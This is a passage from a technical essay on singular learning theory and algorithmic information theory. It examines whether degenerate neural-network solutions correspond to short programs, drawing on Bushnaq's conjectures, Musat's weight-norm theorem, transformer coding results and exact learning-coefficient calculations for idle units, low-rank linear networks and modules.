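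The second conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. In Bushnaq's derivation, a "network" can be any family of functions with real parameters, including polynomials of a fixed degree. No choice of coefficients makes such a polynomial run arbitrary programs, so its parameters can't specify M. Bushnaq at first thought that the conjecture would hold for every architecture that can simulate a bounded universal machine. Recurrent networks, which feed their state back in at each step, can do this, as can transformers in chain-of-thought mode, which write out intermediate steps and read them back. However, the attempted proof for these transformers failed.

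### Weights that a short program leaves over

The obstacle was that unused weights must not disturb the computation, whatever their values. Bushnaq described one attempt in the comments on *From SLT to AIT*. Part of the network simulates the universal machine, and each bit of the program has its own ReLU unit, which the simulator looks up. A short program leaves some of these units unused. A very negative bias keeps an unused unit's output at zero, and the unit's other weights can then take almost any values too small to overcome the bias. This still doesn't allow enough freedom, because the bias itself has to stay negative, or the unit can become active and disturb the computation.

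A simplified count shows the cost. Suppose there are n storage units with independent weights. A unit in use stores its bit correctly at a share u of its settings, and a leftover unit is harmless at a share h. A program of ℓ bits then has a share of u^ℓ · h^(n−ℓ), which in bits is

ℓ · log₂(h/u) + n · log₂(1/h).

In a Turing machine's code, u is 1/2 and h is 1, so the total is ℓ bits. With u = 1/8 and h = 1/2, the total is 2ℓ + n bits. The extra n bits are the same for every program, so they cancel when we compare two programs, but the factor of 2 does not. The n bits also weaken the error bound.

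Padding gives programs of 100 and 110 bits shares of 2^(−100) and 2^(−110), so the odds in favour of the shorter one are 2^10, or 1,024 to one. With a factor of 2 in the exponent, the shares are 2^(−200) and 2^(−220), and the odds are 2^20, or about a million to one. The shorter program still has the larger share, but the odds are squared. If the longer program predicts better by 0.01 bits per example, the odds become even after 1,000 examples in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

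The factor also raises the program-length term in the error bound from 100 bits to 200 for the shorter program. For a million-bit program it adds a million bits, so no constant can absorb it the way a constant absorbs a change of universal machine. The effect is like that of the machine that accepts a description only if it is written twice. The odds above assume that each program's share equals the guaranteed minimum. Other weight settings may carry out the same program differently, so the true odds could be larger or smaller.

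A commenter asked whether one could avoid leftover weights by making the program fill all of them. Bushnaq replied that this would work if every bit of every weight outside the simulator stored one bit of the program, but that this might be even harder to arrange. An inefficient scheme would also work if the leftover bits were completely free. Bushnaq had not tried to prove the conjecture for recurrent networks.

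### Programs that training may not find

Even a proof of both conjectures would apply only to Bayesian learners. Bushnaq had earlier given a talk with a bolder thesis, that training a large network by gradient descent is a low-compute approximation to Solomonoff induction. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, he debated the slides with Kaarel and Dmitry and called them oversimplified. He agreed with Dmitry's objection that gradient descent changes the network a little at a time, so it can reach a solution only if a series of small improvements leads there from a typical starting point.

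The standard example is parity. The label indicates whether an odd number of k particular input bits are 1, and the learner has to discover which k of the n bits matter. A program needs only a short fixed part and at most n bits to list them, and linear algebra can recover the list from little more than n examples. According to a commenter on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a network trained by gradient descent needs close to n^k steps. With n = 100, that is a million steps for k = 3 and 10^20 for k = 10. Dmitry added that a network with a richer training task might still learn parity, but indirectly, and end at a less degenerate solution. The network would then compute a function that has a short program, but its solution would not be the one a Bayesian learner prefers.

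In reply to the same commenter, Furman gave the example of pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but whose outputs no polynomial-time procedure can tell from random ones. A Bayesian learner could identify such a function because some weight settings of a large enough network compute it. If gradient descent could learn it in polynomial time, the same method would break cryptography. Furman still guessed that an analogy with Solomonoff induction, with random weights in place of random code, might be about 80% of the explanation for deep learning.

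Kaarel was unsure that even the Bayesian learner generalises well. In a comment under the dialogue, Kaarel proposed comparing networks with Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates, rather than with programs. A short program that runs for a long time may have no small circuit. This approach still requires showing that a uniform prior over circuits up to some size favours functions with small circuits, as padding does for programs, and that a prior over weights behaves like that prior over circuits.

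Some networks probably lack the second property. When the layers of a feedforward network become infinitely wide, with suitably scaled random weights, Bayesian learning reduces to a form of regression on fixed features. Kaarel calculated that for Boolean inputs these features are parities of subsets of the bits, and expected this regression to generalise about as poorly as fitting a polynomial. Kaarel stressed that the calculation was rough. If it is right, an explanation of good generalisation has to use something that these networks lack. Kaarel suggested the ability to learn intermediate variables, which a circuit computes at its inner gates.

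Furman's evidence for program-like solutions comes largely from such intermediate variables. Chris Olah and colleagues traced connections inside the image classifier InceptionV1 and found that its car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which combine detectors for simpler shapes. Many object categories share the same parts. Furman counts any such composition as a program if it is built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Such findings are good evidence that networks can learn compositional solutions but, as Furman acknowledges, they do not establish that networks always do, or that training consistently prefers the simplest one.

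One commenter on Furman's essay objected that every network is already a program, and that all networks in one architecture have the same description length, the number of weights times their precision. The commenter thought it would be clearer to speak of simple functions. Furman replied that an "effective program" sits between the weights and the function, and that it can be much smaller than the full network if, for example, many units are idle. Two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training. The distinction is useful for λ, which can differ between two such networks. A short effective program guarantees that the function has low K, but a long one does not rule out low K, since the network may compute a simple function in a complicated way.

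The same commenter pointed out that architecture and training on altered copies of the data both affect generalisation, so a preference for short programs cannot be the whole explanation. The commenter also suggested that the additive constant in Kolmogorov complexity may matter more with small datasets. The same concern applies to the second conjecture. If specifying the universal machine in a network's weights takes a million bits, the bound gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of a thousand yes/no labels.

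Another commenter, with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory, objected to the essay's title because "program synthesis" already refers to the field of generating code from specifications and examples, often by plain enumeration. The commenter thought "program induction" would be closer to Furman's meaning. Furman kept "synthesis" because gradient descent seems to build a solution up gradually. The disagreement was mostly about terminology, but Furman also expects this gradual construction to be the biggest difference between deep learning and Solomonoff induction.

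### Partial results since the conjectures

The second conjecture still appears to be open. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide feedforward networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of parameter space. Since small networks can encode small Boolean circuits, this supports part of Kaarel's proposal. But feedforward networks have no loops or external memory, and Ebtekar and colleagues write that it remains to be seen whether the result extends to all short programs.

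One can also choose a prior that favours short programs by design. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) establishes asymptotic compression guarantees for transformers by connecting their weights to prefix-free Turing machines. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, describes this prior as giving probability to sets of weights according to the complexity of the function they compute. Such a prior avoids the problem of leftover weights, but it doesn't explain why an ordinary prior over weights would favour short programs.

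Some researchers have measured how often a feedforward network with random weights computes each Boolean function, and have likened the resulting prior to Solomonoff's universal prior. Sterkenburg finds it neither very useful nor even meaningful to treat the network's prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. The network's prior contains restrictive assumptions of its own, and Sterkenburg thinks a Bayesian analysis should identify them. A proof of the second conjecture would answer much of this criticism for the architectures it covered, because it would bound how much harm those assumptions could do.

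Musat's own negative result on priors is partial. It covers transformers that apply the same block repeatedly, which lets them simulate any Turing machine, and whose weights take values from a fixed finite set. It assumes that each weight is drawn independently from the same distribution and that the network grows without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with small total weight size falls to zero. If that number approaches a finite limit, almost no network produces any output. Priors of this kind therefore cannot favour short programs by favouring small working networks.

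This does not refute the second conjecture, which concerns a network of fixed size with a uniform prior over real-valued weights. Musat also leaves open whether networks with an unlimited number of non-zero weights might still give a reasonable prior over programs. A large network could carry out a short program if its other weights did not interfere, a condition Bushnaq could not arrange. Musat's positive result avoids this difficulty because it concerns only the smallest weights that compute a given function, not how much of the parameter space computes it.

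## Networks whose weight size tracks program length

Musat's positive result compares program length with the size of a network's weights. Let the size of a network be the sum of |w|^p over all its weights, for some fixed p of at least 1. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares, which engineers often keep small during training with a penalty called weight decay. For one class of networks, Musat proves that the smallest size among those that compute a function f is

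smallest size ≈ δ^p · K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where δ is the smallest magnitude that a non-zero weight can have. The ratio of the two sides tends to one as K(f) grows. The theorem covers strings too, since a string s corresponds to the function that always outputs s.

### A looped transformer on a grid

A transformer works on a row of positions, each holding a list of numbers. Its attention step copies information between positions, and its feedforward step then updates each position separately. Musat's transformer repeats these two steps, using the same weights each time. Each round adds an empty position, so the network never runs out of memory. Two readouts determine when it outputs a symbol and when it halts.

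A network can have any number of weights, but each must come from a fixed finite grid that includes 0, ±δ and ±1. Every non-zero weight therefore adds at least δ^p to the size, and δ^p is the constant in the theorem. If δ = 1/8 and p = 2, the constant is 1/64.

The theorem fails without the grid, because a single small weight could encode a program of any length in its digits. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1995 that networks with real-valued weights can compute functions that no program computes, so K can be infinite while the size is finite.

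### Storing a program in the pattern of zeros

The network needs an interpreter and a copy of the program. The interpreter simulates a universal Turing machine, with one position for each tape cell. Attention fetches the machine's state and the symbol it is reading, and the feedforward step writes the new symbol and moves the head. Each round carries out one step of the machine. The interpreter has the same weights for every program, so its share of the weight size becomes negligible for long programs.

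An early version of Musat's proof stored the program with one weight per bit, +δ for a 1 and −δ for a 0. This takes about K(f) weights, too many by a factor of log₂ K(f). The revised construction records the program in the positions of the non-zero weights within a b × b block, where k weights equal δ and the rest are zero. If b and k are both 1,000, there are about 2^11,400 possible patterns, so each non-zero weight accounts for more than 11 bits.

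A reading circuit goes through the block one entry per round, row by row. When it reaches column j, the hidden unit for row i computes

ReLU(W_ij + δ·r_i − δ),

where r_i is 1 for the current row and 0 for every other row. In the current row the two δ terms cancel, and the unit outputs W_ij. In the other rows the input is never positive, so the output is zero. The circuit writes each entry onto the tape. After the last one, the interpreter starts, decodes the pattern into the program, and runs it.

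The block and its reading circuit use at most k + 11b + 10 non-zero weights, so b must grow more slowly than n/log₂ n for an n-bit program. If b = n/(log₂ n)², for example, each non-zero entry records log₂ n bits to leading order, so about n/log₂ n non-zero entries are enough.

Convergence to this limit is slow. For a million-bit program, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, but the most efficient block has b near 4,000 and needs about 117,000 non-zero entries, plus about 44,000 weights to read them. The theorem therefore gives little information about the exact size of small networks.

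### Turning the weights back into a program

Proving that no smaller network would do requires turning any network into a program. If a network has W non-zero weights, at most 2W units matter, because each weight connects two units. One can delete the other units and renumber the rest. A program can then list the non-zero weights and simulate the network.

Each entry in the list takes about 2 log₂ W bits to name the two units, plus a constant number of bits for the value, since the grid is finite. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves log₂(W!) bits, or about W log₂ W. The whole program therefore takes about W log₂ W bits, so W must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

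The logarithm in the theorem thus accounts for the information needed to specify a weight's position. Musat gives the example of a 1,000 × 1,000 grid with a single 1 in each row and column, which describes a permutation of 1,000 items. A network can store this grid with 1,000 non-zero weights and a circuit of similar size to read them. But there are 1,000! permutations, so most have a complexity of about 8,500 bits.

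### Weight penalties in practice

A penalty on weight size can approximate a penalty on program length if it is strong enough to offset the logarithmic factor between the two. Let C be the length in bits of the shortest description of the training data, counting both the program and the corrections to its predictions. If the penalty is (log₂ C)/δ^p bits per unit of size, the network with the lowest penalised loss gives a description whose length divided by C tends to one. This result requires a good estimate of log₂ C and a global minimum over networks of every size.

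Ordinary training meets neither requirement and uses much finer grids. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started from small recurrent networks that each predicted an artificial language perfectly, then trained them further under different penalties. Their perfect network for one language, correctly matched parentheses and brackets, had a 579-bit description. A genetic search that penalised description length shortened it to 327 bits, with a test loss 2% above the optimum. When the same search penalised squared weights instead, it ended at 2,248 bits and a test loss 21% above the optimum. Gradient descent with the usual penalties also moved away from perfect solutions in the three languages where they could apply it.

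Abudy and colleagues encode each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 has a short code because it equals 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 has a long one because it equals 1117/50,000. A penalty on size favours 0.02234. These networks are small and the outcome may depend on the strength of the penalty, but they show how much size and description length can differ when weights have many digits.

Description length is also hard to minimise. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the penalties around an optimal network. The weight-size penalties form smooth surfaces, but the description-length penalty is too irregular for gradient methods.

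### Transformer codes that are optimal up to a constant

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* obtains a closer match to program length by choosing the code for the weights. As in the compression theorem described earlier, a sender transmits weights and then data, here the labels Y for inputs X that the receiver already has. The weights h cost −log₂ α(h) bits under an agreed prior α, and the labels cost −log₂ of their probability under the network. For a suitable family of priors, the shortest such message has a length of at most

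the minimum over f of [K_R(f) − log₂ p(Y | X, f)] + a constant,

where K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program for f within limits R on time and memory. The constant depends on the universal machine but not on the data or the limits. As the limits grow, K_R(f) falls to K(f), up to a constant, and no other code of this two-part kind can do better by more than a constant.

The proof places the program in extra positions in front of the input and encodes each bit as one weight of 1 or −1. The other weights form an interpreter. All layers share the same weights, so a program that runs longer needs more layers but no more weights. The simplest prior gives probability 2^(−ℓ) to the weights compiled from an ℓ-bit program and zero to all others.

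A second theorem uses a prior better suited to gradient descent, in which each weight independently follows a mixture of bell curves. The sender now transmits a probability distribution over weights, and the length of the message depends only on how that distribution differs from the prior. For the program's weights, the prior puts half its probability at 1 and half at −1, so fixing one of them takes one bit. The machine never reads the positions after the end of the program, so their weights can keep the prior distribution and add nothing to the message. An ℓ-bit program therefore takes ℓ bits plus a constant to send. With the single bell curve implicit in weight decay, each program bit would take more than one bit.

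### Whether training finds the short solutions

These guarantees concern the shortest message, which training may not find. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* reports a test in which a transformer had to compute the parity of all the bits in a string. It was trained on 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits and tested on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The table compares ordinary training, training on the mixture-prior code, and training on the same code starting from weights the researchers had compiled from a short algorithm.

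| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Code length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Code length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks classified every training string correctly. Training from random weights missed the compiled solution even though it scored much better on the objective, so the failure lay with the optimiser. The same happened with a much smaller network that only had to copy four bits. Its best total description from a random start was 337 bits, compared with 99 for a solution built by hand. The trained network's prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, under which precise weights take many bits to encode.

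The experiment is far from the limit in which the theorems apply, and the compiled network computes parity directly, without simulating a Turing machine. Even so, it is a clear case in which training does not reach a short solution that scores better on the objective than the solutions it does reach.

### Small weights and free weights

None of these results measures the volume around a solution. A weight of zero adds nothing to a network's size, but the function may depend on that weight staying at zero. In the earlier linear regression with 1,000 inputs, the solution that always returns zero has size zero, yet its λ is 500 because no weight can vary without changing the function.

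Weight size can also differ between solutions with the same function and λ. For example, rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights from 1 and 1 to 4 and 1/4 preserves both but raises the weights' sum of squares from 2 to about 16. In the early version of the paper, Musat conjectured that flat minima are a consequence of small weights. Because rescaling can change weight size without changing λ, any such link would have to concern the smallest network for each function.

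Even in that network, zeros may carry information. In the reading circuit, changing a zero in the block to δ changes the stored pattern. Changing it to a negative number has no effect, because the ReLU outputs zero either way. Suppose the weight could vary continuously between −1 and 1, and the loss rose with the square of any positive value. Its contribution to the neighbourhood volume would be

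V(ε) = (1 + √ε)/2.

This tends to one half as ε goes to zero, so the weight would add nothing to λ but would still reduce the volume by nearly one bit. A 1,000 × 1,000 block with 1,000 non-zero entries has 999,000 such zeros. Together they would add nothing to the norm or λ but would reduce the volume by nearly 999,000 bits, although the block stores a program of only about 11,400 bits.

The early version of the paper claims that a prior favouring small weights gives each output roughly its Solomonoff probability, but the proof has a similar gap. An output's probability under this prior depends on all the networks that produce it, not just the smallest. The proof gives each network with W non-zero weights a probability proportional to 2^(−W) and treats the sum over W as a shrinking geometric series. However, its bound on the number of such networks grows like W^(cW) for some constant c, much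 faster than 2^W, so the claim does not follow.

The transformer codes come closer to degeneracy, because the weights after the end of the program really are free. Suppose that the network has d weights, m of which can hold program bits, and that the program has ℓ bits. The m − ℓ unread weights can take any values. If the loss were smooth, λ at this solution would be at most

(d − m + ℓ)/2,

so each bit removed from the program would lower the bound by one half. This would be a form of the short-to-degenerate claim. The difficulty is that the weights are exactly free only when attention is infinitely sharp and reads one position at a time. Ordinary attention gives every position some influence, so unread weights could interfere with the computation. The code itself does not settle the matter, since it only has to give a short description to one setting of the weights for each function.

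Connecting the norm theorem to λ would require a similar argument for Musat's network, with continuous weights and a smooth loss. This means determining which zero weights can move and how fast the loss rises when they do. The claim that degenerate solutions have short programs faces a further obstacle. The step from weights to programs works because each weight on the grid takes a bounded number of bits to describe. But λ describes what happens as ε goes to zero, and a grid has no other settings arbitrarily close to a solution. With continuous weights, λ is defined, but a single weight can again encode a program of any length.

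## Unused units, low-rank weights and separate modules

The padding argument requires that the parts of a network a simple function doesn't use be free to vary, or nearly so. In small networks, one can calculate exactly how much these parts add to λ, and the amount depends on how they come to be unused.

### What an idle unit costs

A network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output computes a·tanh(bx). If the data contain Gaussian noise, the loss is half the mean squared error plus a constant. When the correct output is always zero, the network fits if and only if a = 0 or b = 0. For small b, tanh(bx) is close to bx, so near a = b = 0 the loss is approximately proportional to a²b², apart from the constant. This is the cross-shaped loss from earlier, with λ = 1/2. Elsewhere on the cross, only one weight has to stay at zero, and λ is still 1/2.

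If the correct output is a\*·tanh(b\*x), with a\* and b\* both non-zero, then changing a alters the output differently from changing b, so the loss rises quadratically in both directions and the unit adds 1. One exception is when x takes only the values 1 and −1. The output then depends only on the product a·tanh(b), so the unit adds 1/2 even though it is in use.

A ReLU unit can also be idle because its input is always negative. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the example of a unit that receives −x₁ − x₂ − 1, where neither x₁ nor x₂ is ever negative. The unit never fires, even after small changes to its weights. Its two input weights, bias and output weight are therefore all free, and it adds nothing to λ. The bias must stay negative, but this changes only the constant in the volume law. So the leftover units that spoiled Bushnaq's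 attempted bound on volume can still add nothing to λ.

A tanh unit is cheapest when it copies a unit that is already in use. Suppose the correct output is a\*·tanh(b\*x) and the network has two units, with input weights b₁ and b₂ both close to b\*. Write β₁ and β₂ for their distances from b\*. The error in the output is then a sum of fixed functions of x, whose first three coefficients are, up to constant factors,

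a₁ + a₂ − a\*,  a₁β₁ + a₂β₂,  a₁β₁² + a₂β₂².

The first two can serve as new coordinates, and each adds 1/2 to λ. If both are zero, then β₁ = −a₂β₂/a₁, and for small a₂ the third is close to a₂β₂². The remaining loss is therefore proportional to a₂²β₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4 by the rule for products. The two units together have λ = 5/4, so the copy adds only 1/4.

| State of a unit with one input and one output | Amount added to λ |
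|---|---|
| tanh, in use | 1 |
| ReLU with a bias, in use | 1 |
| tanh, idle with both weights at zero | 1/2 |
| tanh, copying a unit in use | 1/4 |
| ReLU that never fires | 0 |

Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give an algorithm that can check calculations of this size, because it finds the exact λ of any polynomial loss in two parameters. It plots the exponents of each term as a point, adds everything above and to the right of each point, and takes the convex hull. After suitable changes of coordinates, λ is 1/δ, where the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ). The term a²b² gives the point (2, 2), so δ = 2 and λ = 1/2. The term a²b⁴ gives the point (2, 4), and the diagonal enters the region at (4, 4), so λ = 1/4.

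With more inputs and outputs, the amount an unused unit adds also depends on which of its weights are zero, even though the network computes the same function either way. A tanh unit with ten inputs and one output normally adds 11/2 when it is in use, one half for each weight. If its output weight is zero and its input weights are not, only the output weight has to stay at zero, and the unit adds 1/2. If its ten input weights are zero and its output weight is not, all ten have to stay at zero, and the unit adds 5.

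A unit that never fires on the training data may still fire on other inputs, where its weights would affect the predictions. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related case, in which some weights act only on directions that are absent from the training data. Weight decay pushes such weights towards zero, so those directions have little or no effect on the network's output if they appear in later inputs.

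### Many idle units together

Ten idle tanh units do not cost ten times as much as one, because their outputs can cancel. With one input and one output, the combined output of several units near zero is

x·(Σ aᵢbᵢ) − (x³/3)·(Σ aᵢbᵢ³) + …

The loss is small whenever these sums are small, even if no single product aᵢbᵢ is. Two idle units together therefore have λ = 2/3, three have 5/6 and four have 1.

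These values follow from a formula in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026). The formula gives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and a wide range of smooth activation functions. Kurumadani explains it as a shopping problem. Each input weight of a spare unit is worth one coin, and each output weight allows one purchase. The prices are the powers that appear in the activation function's Taylor series, which for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on. With one input and one output, the shop has a single item at each price. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and can buy a fraction of an item. The number of items bought is the bound on 2λ.

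Two spare units provide two coins, which buy the item at price 1 and a third of the item at price 3. That makes 4/3 items, and λ is at most half that, or 2/3. A hundred spare units provide exactly enough coins for the ten items at prices 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. Together these units have λ = 5, compared with 50 if each added 1/2. Copying a used unit gives a lower λ at first, but this advantage is gone after nine spare units.

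For a single input, the formula agrees with the exact values Aoyagi had derived for tanh. With more inputs, it may give values that are too high. The formula assumes that the network can represent the true function exactly and that the inputs are varied enough to distinguish the terms of the series.

A larger example shows how far the bound supports the short-to-degenerate claim. Suppose a network has ten inputs, one hidden layer of 100 tanh units and one output, and the correct function needs only ten of the units. Those ten units add 55 to λ, and the 90 spare units add at most 1/2 each, or 45 in total. λ is therefore at most 100, while a function that uses every unit normally has λ = 550. Functions that need fewer units therefore have more degenerate solutions, although the spare units may account for almost half of λ. But needing few units is different from having a short program, because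 a short program can run for many steps, which a network with one hidden layer can't do.

### The rank of a linear network

Linear networks are the best-understood case. A linear network with N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs has no activation function, so it computes BAx for two matrices A and B. The functions it can express depend on the rank of BA, which is the number of independent directions in its output. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) reports that Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out λ for every combination of sizes and ranks in 2005.

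Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, set out the four cases of the formula. If the correct map has rank r, and if N + r ≤ M + H, M + r ≤ N + H and H + r ≤ M + N, the global λ is

λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8,

plus 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd. With ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs this becomes 50 − (10 − r)²/8 for even r:

- rank 0: 50 − 100/8 = 37.5
- rank 2: 50 − 64/8 = 42
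- rank 10: 50 − 0 = 50

The network has 200 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 100. All these solutions are degenerate, and those of lower rank are more so, but their λ values span a narrow range. The rank-0 map always outputs zero, which takes a very short program, yet its λ is still three quarters of the value for an invertible matrix with a hundred arbitrary entries.

λ stays so high because of the spare hidden units. With only two hidden units, a map of rank 2 has λ = 18, and the eight extra units in the larger network raise this to 42. For the zero map, the first hidden unit adds 5 to λ, the next two add 4.5 each, and later ones add less and less, until units from the twentieth onwards add nothing.

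The global λ here also depends only on rank. The identity map, which copies its input, has λ = 50, the same as the matrix with arbitrary entries. This architecture gives little support to the short-to-degenerate claim, because an extremely simple function can have as high a λ as any function the network can compute.

### One function at solutions with different λ

The value 37.5 is the lowest λ among the zero map's solutions. Lau and colleagues point out that the formula gives only this minimum. They did not expect λ to vary much between the exact solutions of a linear network, but said they were not certain. For the zero map, one can calculate how much λ varies.

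In the simplest case, A is invertible and B is zero. The entries of BA can then replace the entries of B as coordinates. All 100 have to be zero and A is free, so λ = 50.

The weights have more freedom when both matrices have reduced rank. Suppose A and B both have rank 5, and B sends everything A produces to zero. The 10 × 10 matrices of rank 5 form a 75-dimensional set, so restricting A to this set removes 25 of its 100 degrees of freedom. B must send five independent directions to zero, and each direction imposes ten constraints, for a total of 50. Each of the 75 constraints on A and B adds one half to λ, so λ = 37.5.

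Applying the reduced-rank formula to the parts of A and B that are still undetermined gives the other cases. λ depends only on which of the two ranks is larger.

| Larger of the ranks of A and B | λ of the zero map |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 38 |
| 7 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 42 |
| 9 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 50 |

At all of these solutions the network outputs zero for every input and K is the same tiny number, but λ varies by a third. A Bayesian learner with plenty of data would concentrate on the solutions where λ is 37.5, but measuring λ at a single trained solution might give any value in the table. The zero map with one matrix of rank 8 even has the same λ as the most degenerate solution for a map of rank 2.

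*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* reports that in randomly drawn linear networks λ falls as the number of layers rises. Under Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks, the zero map has a global λ of 37.5 with two 10 × 10 matrices, 33.5 with three, 30 with five and 27.5 with ten. Adding more matrices does not lower it further. An invertible map has λ = 50 at every depth. Depth therefore widens the gap in λ between maps of low and high rank, but even the zero map's λ stays above half that of an invertible map.

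### Estimates of λ against rank

Researchers have also measured the relation between λ and rank. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, choosing 20 different hidden widths from 1 to 100. The rank r of the map equalled the hidden width, so no units were idle. In that case the theory gives

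λ = r(200 − r)/2 = 100r − 0.5r².

The curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.429r², which come to about 4,440 at r = 100, while the theory gives 5,000. The curve has the shape the theory predicts, but its values are about 11% too low. One possible reason is the estimator's pull towards the starting point.

The same study found a different pattern in ReLU autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. The data had 100 coordinates but varied in only r independent directions, and the narrowest layer had r units. The estimates rose almost linearly with r. No formula for these networks was available for comparison, so the linear relationship may not hold for the true values.

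### Linear parts inside nonlinear networks

The reduced-rank formula also applies to parts of ReLU networks. ReLU units that fire on exactly the same inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronised, act as a linear layer when they are on. A group of s synchronised units normally has s² free directions, because one can mix the units' incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. Without synchronisation, the group has only s free directions, one for rescaling each unit.

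For example, suppose a hidden layer connects ten inputs to ten outputs and every unit has a bias. Three ReLU units that fire on different inputs add 10 each to λ, or 30 in total. If they fire on the same inputs, they add 27, because they have six more free directions. Aoyagi proves a general version for networks with one hidden layer, where λ is the sum of the contributions from each group of units that fire together, and each group contributes the λ of a linear network. The calculation assumes that the firing patterns are fixed. This is safe for a finite set of inputs if none of them lies exactly on a unit's threshold, but with continuous inputs a small change in the weights can make units in the same group fire on different inputs.

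Attention heads in a transformer can synchronise too. If two heads always attend to the same positions, information can move from one to the other without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues count 2k² extra free directions for heads of dimension k, if the heads' value matrices have full rank. For k = 64 that is 8,192 directions, which would lower λ by 4,096.

A third kind of freedom comes from activations that vary in fewer directions than the layer has units. For each missing direction, the next layer has one free weight per unit. If the activations of a ten-unit layer span only eight dimensions and the next layer also has ten units, 20 weights are free and λ is lower by 10. Some of this freedom may be the same as the freedom from synchronised units, so one can't always add the two.

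All these savings can be interpreted as reductions in description length, because specifying what a network does takes fewer numbers if it passes on fewer variables or performs fewer distinct operations on them. Those numbers may still be arbitrary, since low-rank weights can have incompressible entries.

### Why λ adds up across separate modules

Suppose that a network consists of two modules with separate weights u and v, and that its loss is a sum L₁(u) + L₂(v), with both terms zero at the solution. If each term is below ε/2, the total is below ε. And if the total is below ε, each term must be as well. The volumes therefore satisfy

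V₁(ε/2) · V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε) · V₂(ε).

Replacing ε by ε/2 changes only the constant in the volume law, so both ends of the inequality shrink with the exponent λ₁ + λ₂. The volume in the middle must do the same, and

λ = λ₁ + λ₂.

The powers of the logarithm also add, so the multiplicity is m₁ + m₂ − 1. Aoyagi proves the rule for any number of modules, and Jaudon (2026) proves it in a more general geometric setting in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*.

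Bushnaq and colleagues used additivity in 2024 to argue that training should favour modular networks. Moving along a free direction in one module can restrict the free directions in another only if the two modules interact. The simplest example of such an interaction is the loss w₁²w₂². At the origin, either weight can move alone without raising the loss, but moving both raises it. This interaction makes λ equal to 1/2, whereas it would be 0 if the two directions were independent.

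Interaction also removes freedom when one module reads a variable inside another. Suppose the first module computes a·b·x in two steps, first bx and then a times the result. Its output depends only on the product ab, so this module has λ = 1/2. Suppose a second module then reads bx through a fixed connection, so that any change in bx would change the second module's output. Now neither b nor ab can vary, so a and b together add 1 to λ instead of 1/2.

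To handle the general case, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty to the first module's loss for each variable that the second module reads, equal to the mean squared change in that variable. The remaining free directions do not affect the second module, so λ for the whole network is again the sum of the two modules' λs, with the first module's λ calculated from the penalised loss. Each additional variable that the second module reads can raise this sum but cannot lower it.

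A weak connection matters less at a finite tolerance. Under the assumption that the constraints are independent and otherwise similar, a connection of weight w removes a fraction

1 − 2 · (log w / log ε)

of the freedom that a connection of weight 1 would remove. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the fraction is 2/3 for w = 0.1, 1/3 for w = 0.01 and zero for w = 0.001. Two connections of 0.01 therefore do about as much damage as one connection of 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues offer this only as a first guess, since real constraints are rarely independent.

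The argument is weak because it holds the weights between the modules fixed. In an ordinary network, those weights are parameters too, and keeping them at zero may raise λ. For example, the identity map on ten inputs has λ = 5 as ten separate modules with one weight each, but λ = 50 as a single 10 × 10 matrix, because the 90 weights between modules must all stay at zero. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not determined how much such weights add to λ. They conclude that modularity favours a low λ only if all else is equal, which it may not be in real networks.

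### From weights in use to a program

These structures do lead from a network to a program. Suppose that W numbers are enough to specify what the network does, once one has removed idle units and replaced low-rank matrices by their factors. Suppose also that rounding each number to b bits leaves the function unchanged. A program can then contain a description of the architecture, the W rounded numbers, and instructions for running the network. So

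K(f) ≤ W · b + A,

where A is the length of everything except the numbers. If whole units are idle, A needs to state only how many units each layer has left. If single weights are zero here and there, the program also has to list which ones, and this takes about log₂ of the number of possible patterns. Musat's theorem has a logarithmic factor for the same reason.

In the network with ten inputs and 100 tanh units, a function that needs only ten units has W = 110. At eight bits per weight, a program for it takes 880 + A bits, whereas listing all 1,100 weights would take 8,800 + A bits. A 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 takes 36 numbers instead of 100, or 288 bits instead of 800.

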